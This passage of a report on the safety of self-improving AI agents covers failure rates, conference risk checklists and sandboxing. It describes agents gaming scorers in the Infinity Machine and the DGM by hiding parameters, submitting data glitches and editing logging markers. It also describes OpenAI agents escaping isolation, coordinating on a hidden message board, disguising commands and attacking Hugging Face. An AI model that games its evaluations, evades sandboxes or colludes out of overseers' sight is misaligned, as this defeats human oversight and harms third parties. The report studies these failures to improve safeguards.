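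In another appendix, Zhang and colleagues say they are confident that their work "was never unsafe", but warn that scaled-up versions could be. That confidence has to rest on the sandbox and the other safeguards, since a search of unstated size can't support it.

### Gamed scorers in the Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives the fullest account of failures among the five, and the only one that classifies the outcome of every run in its main experiments. The system is a research agent for problems whose answers a program can check. Ganesan, an independent researcher, applied it to fourteen problems over six days in October 2026. Agents submitted solutions, and a scoring program graded them. Agents exploited a weakness in the scoring program four times, usually within a single round.

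One task was to build the smallest neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers, measured by its number of adjustable values, or parameters. The best legitimate design had five. In the next session, the agents lowered the reported count to one in two and a half minutes by keeping the other values where the counter did not include them. In a search for a quantum error-correcting code, the scorer gave partial credit for near misses, and an unconfirmed candidate outscored a confirmed code.

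The other two cases came from a search for undiscovered planets, which show up as small dips in a star's brightness. Agents first submitted glitches in the data, including dips of 500 to 1,200%, although a star's brightness can't fall by more than 100%. Ganesan tightened the rules. An agent then noted in its records that two categories of event had no cap on extra credit, and submitted 240 events in one and 39 in the other.

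In two of the four cases, the agents had described the loophole in their own reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Ganesan concludes that reading the agents' notebooks is an easy way to detect gaming. It is easy, but on these figures it would have caught only half of the known cases, and there may be others that nobody has found. Some agents also reported faults in Ganesan's own code instead of exploiting them, such as a checking tool that crashed because of unfilled placeholders.

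Ganesan's outcomes table covers 104 runs. In 39 of them the agent beat the solution it started from, but eight of those gains were wholly or partly due to a scorer that Ganesan later fixed, so about one apparent improvement in five was suspect. This is the closest thing to a rate outside the STOP paper, though it depends on the scorers as much as on the agents. Stricter scorers would have lowered it, and any undiscovered flaws would raise it.

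These cases provide little evidence about the effects of self-modification, even though the system is described as self-improving. The Infinity Machine can propose changes to its own prompts and tools, but the one change it derived and put forward for adoption failed a cost limit. All the results on the fourteen problems came from the original scaffold, apart from changes that Ganesan made by hand. Ordinary agents working towards a score gamed it without rewriting themselves. The DGM's hallucination run is a better starting point for studying whether agents that rewrite themselves do this more often, although its counts are missing.

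Ganesan also reports a failure of the checks themselves. In one fully autonomous run, an agent wrote the scorer for its own research problem and got the direction wrong, so a record-breaking answer would have scored below the existing record. Automated validation, an adversarial audit and an independent recheck all missed the mistake because they tested whether the scorer accepted valid answers, but not whether it gave better answers better scores. The mistake did no harm in that run because no agent found a record-breaking answer.

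Ganesan saw no attempts to read hidden test data or escape the sandbox but, unlike the STOP team, had not searched the records systematically for them. Ganesan therefore describes the result as "an absence of observed incidents, not a measured rate", and is more careful on this point than any of the other papers.

### What finding nothing rules out

Suppose that someone inspects n agents for a certain failure and finds no case. A true rate p would produce that result with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. For 80 agents,

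p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037.

Finding no cases in 80 inspected agents is therefore still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.7%, almost nine times the 0.42% that Zelikman and colleagues measured for GPT-4. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of agents inspected. Lowering it to 0.42% would require inspecting about 710 agents and finding no cases.

A clean result is also likely in a run of this size if the failure is real but rare. At a rate of 0.42%, a perfect inspection of 80 independent agents would find no failures about 71% of the time.

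The 3.7% limit assumes that reviewers catch every case. If they catch three in four, the limit rises to about 4.9%, and if they catch half, it rises to about 7%. The limit also assumes that the agents are independent, but 80 agents descended from a few lineages provide less information than 80 unrelated ones. Outsiders cannot calculate a limit for the DGM because the paper does not give the number inspected. Ganesan's 104 runs would have given a limit of about 2.8% if someone had read every record and found no cases.

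Inspection can fail badly when the system being inspected has adapted to it. Dharna and colleagues recall a 2001 experiment with small self-copying programs. To prevent mutations that made the programs copy themselves faster, the researchers tested each mutant in a separate environment and discarded the fast ones. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it lasted. They were far simpler than a language model and had no plan to deceive anyone, but selection had favoured whatever passed. In such a case, even a large number of clean tests is no evidence of how a program behaves outside them.

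### What each kind of report can support

A measured failure rate can be used to forecast failures under similar conditions and to test whether a remedy works. Zelikman and colleagues could tell that their warning did not work because they had a rate to compare it with. *The AI Scientist* recommends strict sandboxing, and Ganesan tightened the scorers. Both steps are sensible, but neither publication has before-and-after rates to show how much they helped. Rates also go out of date quickly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had different rates on the same test, which suggests that anyone who puts a 2026 model into a published scaffold should measure again.

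A single well-documented incident shows that a hazard can occur, which is enough reason to list it, but not how the hazard ranks against others or whether it is becoming rarer. The strength of the evidence depends on the records of the incident. The DGM team published the instruction, the score and the code change, so readers can judge the case. The argument about The AI Scientist's time-limit incident continues because the corresponding records are missing.

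Authors who find no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate, provided they report how many agents they inspected, what they looked for and how much they probably missed. Without those details, readers learn only that the authors noticed no failures. The DGM keeps every modification in its archive, so a few people could probably check the 80 from one run against a written list of failures in a few days. If they found none and had missed little, the authors could replace "no evidence" with "probably fewer than four in a hundred".

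## Risk statements that conferences require

Peer review is usually when someone outside a research team can ask for missing details, such as how many agents the team inspected. AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, whose organisers set their own questions about risk and ethics. The main conferences for research on self-improving AI are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and those of the ACL (the Association for Computational Linguistics), which cover language technology.

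### The NeurIPS impact statement of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring a statement of "broader impact" with every submission. Authors had to discuss both positive and negative outcomes, and the statement did not count towards the page limit. Those with purely theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) notes that the instructions left it unclear whether a statement could get a paper rejected. NeurIPS promised not to reject a submission solely because of its statement, but reserved the right to reject on ethical grounds.

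About 9% of submissions had no statement, and most had one about 100 words long. In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted a paper that year, the majority had spent less than two hours on their statement.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read statements from the 1,899 published papers in random order and grouped passages by theme, stopping at 300 statements when further ones added little. A few authors gave detailed cases, such as the effect of their method on parole decisions. Others named only benefits, or wrote that the consequences were hard to discuss because they depended on the application. Some warned that a method could fail if its assumptions did not hold, without saying who would be worse off. Because the analysis covers only what authors chose to write about, it can't show whether writing the statement changed anyone's research.

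### What the current forms ask

NeurIPS had moved to a checklist by 2021 and no longer requires a separate impact section. Authors who discuss harms in the main text must now fit this into their nine pages. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (Steiner, Jalalvand et al., 2026), a paper on simulating fusion experiments, reproduces the current checklist. One of its 16 questions is whether the paper discusses positive and negative societal impacts. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and give a reason. Under the guidelines, they should consider harm from a system that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results, and from misuse.

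NeurIPS does not expect authors to mention every harm that a general technical advance could make easier. Its example is an algorithm for optimising neural networks, which might also help people train deepfake generators faster. This exemption is sensible for most papers, since otherwise thousands of them would carry the same paragraph, but it suits self-improving agents badly. The DGM is a general method, so researchers who build a similar system could apply the exemption in good faith and leave out the risk of AI development outpacing human oversight.

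The checklist also includes a question about safeguards for releasing "data or models" with a high risk of misuse. A scaffold is code, so this question does not clearly cover it. The checklist's question about code is whether it is openly available.

Other NeurIPS rules are broader. NeurIPS asks authors in its Code of Ethics to consider foreseeable injury from direct use, side effects or misuse. It tells reviewers in its 2026 handbook that a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method raises a clear ethics concern. Reviewers may ask for a revision or recommend rejection. A reviewer of a self-improving agent would have to decide whether this rule or the exemption for general advances applies.

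For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires a statement on how authors used AI but only recommends an ethics statement, and authors who see no ethical issue need not write one. The DGM paper includes an ethics statement, but the rule lets authors who overlook a risk skip it. Authors must also accept ICLR's code of ethics, which includes a duty to disclose a system's limitations and potential problems. ICLR planned to review the code every year at first, but lists its last review as August 2020.

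The ACL conferences share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review. Every author answers a checklist that includes the question, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" In its guidance, ACL Rolling Review asks authors to consider dual use and suggests remedies such as gated release, which limits who can obtain a model. Papers on foundational work need to discuss risks only if their authors see a path to an application.

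Neither the checklists nor the codes of ethics of NeurIPS and ICLR mention self-improving AI. The NeurIPS rules treat agents as tools that researchers use, and require authors to describe them when they are an important part of the method. NeurIPS recommends that reviewers run submitted code only in a container, a virtual machine or a cloud computer cut off from the network, because nobody has vetted it. However, the checklist has no question about whether the authors took the same precaution.

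### What happens to an answer

NeurIPS reviewers may use the checklist as an aid. They score a paper on quality, clarity, significance and originality, but not separately on risk. To judge significance, they are asked whether others are likely to use the ideas or build on them. Wide reuse of a self-improving agent therefore counts in a paper's favor, though it also increases the number of people who could run the system unsafely. Ethics can affect the overall score, because reviewers can give the lowest grade to a paper with "unaddressed ethical considerations".

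An answer of "No" or "N/A" is generally not grounds for rejection at NeurIPS, and ACL Rolling Review has a similar rule. Both want authors to be honest about weaknesses, and penalizing "No" would encourage false "Yes" answers. However, ACL Rolling Review can reject a submission without full review if authors systematically omit justifications for their answers. *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), also from ACL Rolling Review, warns that misleading answers can have the same result.

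Ethics review is a separate step that most papers never reach. At NeurIPS it starts mainly when a reviewer, or an area chair who oversees a group of reviewers, flags a concern. Ethics reviewers then comment on possible harms and recommend changes. Each handles up to five papers, and the main review period in 2026 is two weeks. Only the main programme committee can reject a paper, and NeurIPS describes rejection on ethical grounds as rare in its call for ethics reviewers. Authors whose papers are accepted choose whether to publish their ethics review, so the public may never see the most expert comments on a paper's risks.

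In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) reserve a full ethics review for research with an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. They wrote the guidelines partly to reduce needless flags, and they tell reviewers that an incomplete checklist does not justify a full review. A reviewer could still object that a paper fails to consider harmful applications, which ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* lists as an ethical issue. But a test based on current norms is poorly suited to a risk that grows as the norms change. Once many groups publish agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, another such paper falls within the norms and no longer meets the test for a full review.

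Conference review also comes late, after the experiments are over. The method is often public by then, because both NeurIPS and ICLR accept papers already posted as preprints. The AI Scientist, for example, was available as a preprint about two years before *Nature* published an account of it. At ICLR, even a rejected paper stays online with its reviews. Ethics review can improve how authors describe a risk, but it can seldom keep a method from circulating.

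### What authors wrote at EMNLP 2025

In 2025, EMNLP, a language processing conference, became the first ACL conference to publish the completed checklists of its accepted papers under the new policy. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 responses and the justifications that authors gave. They used a language model to extract the answers from the files and found only three errors in the 2,911 items they checked by hand. The extracted answers are therefore reliable, but how to interpret them is less certain.

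They report that 53% of main-track authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. This figure appears to combine "No" and "N/A" answers. Jinnath and Zhao count 223 "No" answers to the risk question, about 12% of the 1,809 main-track checklists, so most of the 53% probably answered "N/A". Authors do not have to justify "N/A", so readers can't tell whether they considered the question or skipped it. A "No" is also ambiguous, because it means that the paper does not discuss risks, not that it claims there are none.

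The remaining authors may not all have discussed risks, since some answered "Yes" and pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical weaknesses. Jinnath and Zhao did not check the "Yes" answers systematically, so the share of papers that lack a real discussion of harm could be higher than 53%, even if the share that carelessly dismissed the question is lower.

A second finding is that 44.9% of the 2,074 justifications for "No" across the checklist were poor or empty. They were graded by length alone, and only those over ten words counted as adequate. This rule can accept long evasions and reject short answers even when they are complete. It would reject one of the paper's own examples of an explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", which has eight words.

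Blank justifications are firmer evidence because they need no interpretation. They made up about 10% of the total. The risk question had the highest share of blanks, at 17.1%, or roughly 38 papers, compared with 3.1% for the question about disclosing the use of AI assistants. Authors who answered "No" were thus less likely to explain that answer on the risk question than on the AI assistant question.

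The third finding is that some authors contradicted themselves on the checklist, for instance by answering that they had used no data or code and then that they had documented it. The share of such checklists is 6% in the abstract but 15.5% in the detailed results (281 of the 1,809 in the main track). Either figure suggests that some authors filled in the form carelessly, which the conference could partly prevent by disabling questions that no longer apply. None of the contradictions involved the risk question, so they are only indirect evidence of how seriously authors took it.

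The study covers accepted papers at one conference, few of which are likely to concern self-improving agents, and has no earlier year for comparison. It can't show whether authors answer more carefully when they know their answers will become public, as ACL Rolling Review hoped. Some authors may not have known this when they filled in the form, though Jinnath and Zhao believe they did. The announcement, made on June 11, 2025, was addressed to authors planning to commit papers to EMNLP, a step that follows submission for review.

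### Companies without a form to fill in

Safety reporting is often thin outside universities too. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents from public sources such as product manuals and company policies. They recorded 45 items of information about each agent and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries (56%), compared with 17% of entries overall.

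A company may have tested its agent without publishing the results. Staufer and colleagues recorded only features specific to the agent, so the index leaves out tests of the underlying model. This choice is useful here because nearly all the agents ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and a safety report on one of those models does not cover the tools and permissions that an agent's developer adds. The problem is greater for self-improving agents, since the scaffold is the part that changes.

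The comparison with EMNLP is loose because one study examined products and the other examined papers. Still, conference authors must at least answer a question about risk, and readers can see when the answer is "No". But most of the safety entries in the index contain nothing for readers to assess.

### Does asking the question help?

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends extending the NeurIPS requirement for risk statements to all conferences, on the grounds that researchers will think about harm if they can't publish without doing so. It also warns that a statement written after the research is done, to avoid rejection, could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived work. It recommends that researchers assess the likely effects before starting a project and use the assessment to choose their methods.

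*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 59% favoured review before publication for work with some chance of adverse impact. Only 17% of those invited took part, so the respondents may have cared more about the subject than the people who didn't respond.

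Short NeurIPS statements, blank justifications and unexplained "N/A" answers fit the worry about an ethics stamp. They do not disprove the argument about reflection, because an author may think hard and write little, and a researcher who abandons a dangerous project does not submit a checklist. Showing that the question works would require cases in which it changed an experiment or a release. Neither the EMNLP study nor the part of the NeurIPS analysis on how authors expressed consequences measures this.

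Incentives may also weaken the forms. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 anonymous submissions in which papers with more "Yes" answers on a reproducibility checklist were accepted more often. This may be because better papers have more to report, but an author who sees the pattern still has a reason to answer "Yes", whatever the official policy on "No".

The argument for a public record has better support. Outsiders could measure how authors answered at EMNLP only because the conference published the checklists, and they can ask any of those authors about a missing explanation. The value of that record depends on the questions. A team can answer "Yes" to "Did you discuss any potential risks?" and cite a paragraph of generalities. For a self-improving agent, a conference could instead ask how many modified versions the team inspected, what they looked for, and which files and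 networks the agent could reach.

Organisers could test whether more specific questions work better. NeurIPS, which already runs randomised experiments on its review process, could give the specific questions to half of the submitters of work on self-modifying agents and the general question to the rest. Reviewers who do not know the purpose of the trial could then judge which papers describe the risks more fully.

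## Testing in a sandbox

When researchers explain which files and networks an agent could reach, they usually say they ran it in a sandbox. The word can mean anything from a time limit on a script to a separate virtual machine with no internet connection. Readers therefore need to know which limits a team set, which program enforced them, and whether the agent could edit that program.

### The layers of a sandbox

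One layer of a sandbox separates the agent's processes and files from the rest of the machine. Many AI projects use a container, which gives a program its own view of the file system and of other running processes. Containers share the host computer's kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory and hardware. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which gives an attacker one more barrier to break through. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running AI-written code. In the product based on ordinary containers, the code ran on the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the code escape the sandbox.

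Sandboxes that use the same type of isolation can differ in strength. Andronchik and Lokhmakov listed 14 operating-system features linked to known kinds of attack and checked how many of them code in each sandbox could reach. Code in the container product could reach 11, while code in two virtual-machine products could reach 7 and 12. A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, but the spread means that "we used a virtual machine" is an incomplete description. Updates also matter. One product's default installation had gone 399 days without a new version of its isolation software. Another product's isolation software had no published security flaws, but it also had no public programme of automated testing and no academic study. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not count the lack of published flaws as a sign of safety.

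Network limits determine which other computers the agent can contact. Cutting the connection entirely is simplest, but most agents need to call a foundation model on a provider's servers, and many need to install software packages. A team can keep the program that calls the model outside the sandbox and pass only commands in. For packages, it can offer a mirror, which is a local copy of a public software collection. Each exception is a route that someone has to secure. A service that fetches packages on request, for example, needs its own internet connection.

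Caps on time, memory and spending limit the damage from a runaway program or an agent that keeps working on a hopeless task. The Infinity Machine caps spending on model use at $4 per run by default. It checks the total before every model call, so a run should exceed the cap by no more than the price of one call.

Finally, a team can keep passwords, access keys, scoring code and hidden answers out of the sandbox. An agent could use passwords or access keys to act elsewhere in the team's name, and it could use the scoring code or hidden answers to raise its score without doing the work. Leaving a key out removes the risk that the agent will misuse it, which a network filter would only reduce.

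### How published systems confined their agents

The AI Scientist had almost no built-in isolation when its developers first described it in 2024. It started runaway processes and saved a terabyte of files. Limits on process count and disk space would have stopped both, whatever the cause.

The DGM team ran its agents in isolated sandboxes, both when they modified themselves and when they attempted tasks, with a strict time limit on each execution. Zhang and colleagues add in their ethics statement that the agents had limited network access and could not modify the host. The statement also says that self-improvement covered the agent's own code "and evaluation harnesses", whereas the main text mentions only the agent's code. This may be loose wording, but the difference matters because an agent that can edit the program that evaluates it is under much weaker control.

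*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the DGM that lets agents change more of themselves. One editable program contains both a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which rewrites the task agent and itself. The researchers ran the agents' code in Docker containers with a restricted workspace, no general internet access, and limits on time, memory and computing power. The starting agent's command-line tool can still install common packages from a mirror, according to its instructions. The researchers also withheld the test tasks from the agents and used them only for final scoring.

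The Infinity Machine keeps its scoring programs, private test data, archive of past versions, budget and rules for accepting changes in a protected core. The system may edit its prompts, tools, notes and procedure for proposing improvements. Its agents work either in containers with a read-only system disk and none of the core's files, or in cloud sandboxes that the system controls in the same way. Ganesan varies network access by job. In the autonomous mode, the agent that looks for a research problem and the agent that audits the scorer can use the internet, but the agent that rechecks the final result cannot.

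All these systems were experiments with a planned end, but *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in continuous public use. By August 2026, it had been rewriting its own code for 161 days while exchanging messages with people by email, social media and other channels, and its model use had cost about $110,600. The agent needs network access for this work, so the team instead restricts which tools a public conversation can trigger.

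| System | Isolation | Caps | Kept outside the agent's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024) | Almost none built in | Time limit on experiments | Disputed, at least for the time limit |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Isolated sandboxes, limited network access | Time and resources | Host machine, selection of agents |
| Hyperagents | Docker containers, no general internet access | Time, memory and computing power | Test tasks, evaluation and, in the main experiments, selection |
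| Infinity Machine | Docker containers or cloud sandboxes, network access by job | About an hour and $4 per run | Scorers, private data, budget, rules for accepting edits |
| Ouroboros | Short list of permitted tools on public channels | External spending limit | Supervisor, spending limit, stop command |

### Limits inside and outside the editable code

An agent can remove any limit written into code that it is allowed to edit. The STOP team's sandbox setting was in such code, which is why the team could count how often a model's edits switched it off. The AI Scientist's time limit may also have been in code that the agent could edit.

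Ganesan lets the agent edit anything it could have a legitimate reason to change, except whatever would let it change its own grade. The core checks every proposed edit and rejects it if any protected file differs by even a single byte. It also holds back any edit that raises the score by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, until a person has looked at it. This is sensible because a very large gain can mean that the agent has broken the scorer.

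The Ouroboros supervisor handles the stop command before it reaches the agent, then ends all the agent's processes. The agent also can't raise its spending limit with its ordinary tools. But the system's owner chooses how much else to protect. One mode blocks all edits to the agent's own code, and another allows edits except to the files that govern the agent. The most permissive mode allows edits to those files too, subject to review, so their safety depends on the review process.

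Even a protected scorer can depend on evidence that an agent can edit. The agent that gamed the DGM's hallucination test did not need to alter the hidden detector, because the detector relied on markers from logging code that the agent could edit. The Infinity Machine avoids this weakness in one respect, because its core records each tool call directly instead of relying on the agent's account of what it ran.

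Some researchers see these outer limits as temporary. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues write that keeping selection and evaluation fixed makes experiments safer and more stable but prevents full self-modification. They describe letting agents change both processes as a promising direction, and report preliminary experiments in which agents modified the selection routine. The DGM team, by contrast, had earlier suggested a permanent part of the system that the agent could not modify and that could halt the rest. If later versions make the selection and evaluation code editable, the safety record of systems that kept it fixed will not apply to them.

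### Containment and evidence

A sandbox can reduce the harm an agent does during a run. Researchers may also treat a run without incident as evidence that the agent is safe, but that is a separate claim that needs its own support. The DGM paper comes close to merging the two claims when it attributes the project's safety to sandboxing and the limits of current models, and then reports that nobody found harmful behaviour.

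The better a sandbox works, the less an absence of harm reveals about the agent inside. Suppose that an agent tries to get out in one run out of ten and that the sandbox stops 99% of attempts. The chance of an escape in any one run is then 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The chance that 80 independent runs pass without an escape is

0.999⁸⁰ ≈ 0.92.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of attempting an escape in each of 80 test runs, which would mean about eight attempts in total. A team that looks only for successful escapes would probably find none. If the team logged every attempt, the chance of seeing none would be 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.02%. The team therefore learns more about the agent from records of blocked connections and refused commands than from the absence of escapes. The agent must not be able to edit those records.

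Even with good logs, a sandbox test provides evidence only about the system, model, tasks and limits tested. If an agent never contacted an outside server, that isn't evidence of restraint if it had no connection, or if its task was routine coding that gave it little reason to look outside. To learn more, a team would have to create opportunities deliberately, such as by planting a fake access key that only records its use.

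### Why isolation does not stop reward hacking

A sandbox can't block all reward hacking, because an agent must be able to submit its work for scoring. For example, a planet search can return glitches in the data instead of planets without breaking any file or network rule. The Infinity Machine's agents gamed their scorers four times. Its protected core prevented them from editing the scorers but could not correct a scorer that rewarded the wrong thing.

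Hidden test tasks help with the narrower problem of memorisation. An agent can't memorise answers it has never seen, so a gain on hidden tasks is better evidence of real ability than a gain on the tasks used for selection. In the *Hyperagents* coding experiment, the median score across five runs rose from 14% to 34% on the 50 training tasks. On the full benchmark, most of which the agents had not seen, it rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, so much of the improvement was real. However, the system had already used training scores to decide which agents to keep, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the tests does not prevent agents from gaming those scores.

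### Stronger models, wider access and later generations

A scaffold developed in one sandbox can be used in another setting. *Hyperagents* tested this with agents that had improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, giving them the new task of grading solutions to competition mathematics. Neither the transferred agents nor the original ones could do this at first. The team then froze each meta agent and let it make 50 rounds of changes to the task agent. Almost all of the gain came from transferring the meta agent. The best task agents made by the transferred meta agents reached a median score of 63%, while those made by the original meta agent stayed at zero.

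These experiments measured ability, not safety, but they show that a procedure for making improvements can become useful in settings where nobody tested it. Any tendencies it developed along the way, such as dropping slow checks, could carry over to those settings.

A stronger model can also test the same sandbox harder. A weak model may leave the isolation intact because it can't find or exploit a flaw, so its clean record partly reflects its limited ability. Longer runs can also make the test harder, since they give an agent more chances to try unusual approaches.

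### Do safety failures survive self-modification?

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, an October 2026 study led by researchers at Tulane University, tested what happens to faults over successive generations of a program. The team used small programs that decide whether an action is allowed, such as whether a user's consent still covers a request. The first version of each program, called the founder, was correct. A language model repeatedly rewrote the program to make it more efficient or easier to understand. In each generation, the model produced two new versions, and a fixed rule chose which would run next. Separate logs recorded what each program did. Refusing every request did not count as safe and correct behaviour, because the programs also had to complete permitted work.

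A sensible edit could become unsafe when conditions change. For example, suppose a founder program checks permission before every action. To save time, the model edits it to store the answer and check again only when the user's access token, a kind of digital pass, changes. The edited program passes all the tests. Later, the service starts to let one person delegate permission to another. If the first person withdraws that permission, the token stays the same, so the program continues to act without permission.

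In the first experiment, 72 lineages of programs went through four generations with full testing before the researchers introduced a change of this kind. After the change, 22 of the 24 lineages edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs more often failed to complete permitted work, while Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. All the founding programs still worked. The researchers chose a change that would test such shortcuts, so 22 out of 24 is not a natural failure rate. The result does show that programs can pass every test while depending on an assumption nobody has written down.

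A second experiment used the DGM's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive, and followed 48 lineages. In 22 of them, the stored scores continued to favour an unsafe program through 100 rounds of editing, even though all 22 archives contained a correct alternative. The unsafe programs had earned high scores before the change, and the system was still using those scores.

Rescoring the archive largely solved the problem. In a comparison over 60 rounds, it cut the number of lineages with an unsafe program from 22 to zero on the original tests, and from 25 to 3 on new combinations of events that had played no part in selection. Rescoring can find only the faults that the current tests cover.

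The first experiment also showed that the program about to run most needs a fresh check. When the researchers rechecked only the program that the model would edit next, 22 of the 72 lineages still ran unsafe code at the end. When they rechecked the program about to run, none did on the original tests.

A fault could persist even after a test had detected it. A common rule keeps the current version if every proposed replacement fails, even if that version has failed too. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 faulty programs to repair. The current program and both replacements all failed in six of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases and eight of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Keeping the current program left all of these cases unsafe, while returning to the founder made them all safe. Three other models left 14 of the 42 programs unsafe after six generations of editing the faulty code, compared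 with one when they edited the founder instead.

Programs still improved under the safer rules. Over 12 generations, lineages with full testing ended with fully correct programs that needed on average over 43% less computation to run than the founders. So did lineages that returned to an older version only after it had passed the current tests. That reduction excludes the computation used for testing, which could exceed it for a program that runs only briefly.

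The study used small authorization programs with a correct founder, an editing model that stayed the same, and researchers who supplied new tests as soon as the rules changed. A self-improving coding agent may have none of these advantages. Its editor changes along with everything else, and a coding benchmark is unlikely to include a test for withdrawn consent. The results are evidence of how an archive can preserve a fault, but they do not measure how often this happens in practice. They are still a good reason to retest the agents in an old DGM archive when restarting it in a new setting.

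### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, isolation failed at OpenAI, which had far more money and staff than any academic group. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

Some agents found a way to communicate through an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Only a small minority of the agents used the board, but one agent's discovery was available to every agent that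 found the board. A calculation that treats each run as independent would not account for this sharing.

A mistake in the benchmark gave many of the agents on the board tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. METR's investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked, and less an attempt to steal answers. The agents could already produce an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Keeping a scorer out of reach can stop an agent from editing it, but the agent may still have a reason to look for it.

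OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The people who led the response to a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance of that activity. They closed the weaknesses they knew of and restarted the tests, and within days agents found new routes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The attack on Hugging Face began around July 11, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening.

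METR's investigation, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, also has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events between July 7 and 13, so the account of the earlier warnings comes only from OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated were misleading because an agent had disguised some of its commands, although only on a small scale.

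*AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that Anthropic looked for similar cases after the OpenAI incident and found that several of its models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and broken into three organisations. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. It wants companies to log such cases systematically and have outsiders examine the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

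The OpenAI agents were not rewriting their own code, and an academic experiment with a few agents on routine programming tasks gives its agents much less reason or opportunity to break out. But package services are common in academic set-ups too, and impossible tasks can appear in any benchmark. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had solved. To save computing power, the DGM team used coding tasks that people had already checked were solvable. On this evidence, that choice may also have made the experiment safer.

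### Has sandboxing been enough so far?

Researchers who rely on sandboxes can fairly reply that isolation is necessary, cheap and has worked in academic projects. The DGM team reported no harmful behaviour over a two-week run. Ganesan, working alone with a laptop and a cloud account, kept the scorers and private data out of the agents' reach throughout a project that used about $180 of model time. The agents that proposed solutions ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far newer model than the DGM's, so a small project can isolate recent models too. Although sandboxing failed at OpenAI, small teams still have good reason to use it, because it costs them little and prevents ordinary accidents.

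The reply is convincing for harm during short, small experiments. It covers only some of the harm from reuse, because not every copy of the code comes with the developers' sandbox, and users may not isolate the code themselves. It also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues warn that safeguards such as sandboxing may become strained or unworkable as self-improving systems grow more capable. A team that puts a newer model into an old scaffold should therefore run a dedicated test before the experiment, in which the model tries to break out of the sandbox.

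## Publishing the code

Once researchers publish a self-improving agent, other people choose the computer it runs on, the foundation model it uses and how closely to monitor it. The researchers describe their experiment as safe, but the code was only one part of that experiment.

### The DGM's release plan and its repository

The DGM's public code repository contains the starting agent, its tools and prompts, the program that runs the evolutionary loop, the code for both benchmarks, and the starting agent's test results. Zhang and colleagues also link to a folder with everything the foundation models wrote during the paper's experiments. To start a run, a user adds access keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, checks that Docker works, downloads the benchmarks and enters one command.

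Zhang and colleagues described a plan for this release in the paper. The table compares that plan with the README, the page of instructions that visitors to a repository see first.

| Release plan in the paper | What the README offers |
|---|---|
| Code, prompts, evaluation code and full agent logs | Code and prompts in the repository, model output in a linked folder |
| No components that grant elevated system access | None in the file list, but users who get a permission error are told to join the machine's Docker group, which gives their programs roughly an administrator's powers |
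| Default sandboxing | A Docker set-up, which users check before the first run |
| Guardrails | None besides the Docker set-up |
| Clear documentation of intended use | Steps for running the system, and a safety warning |

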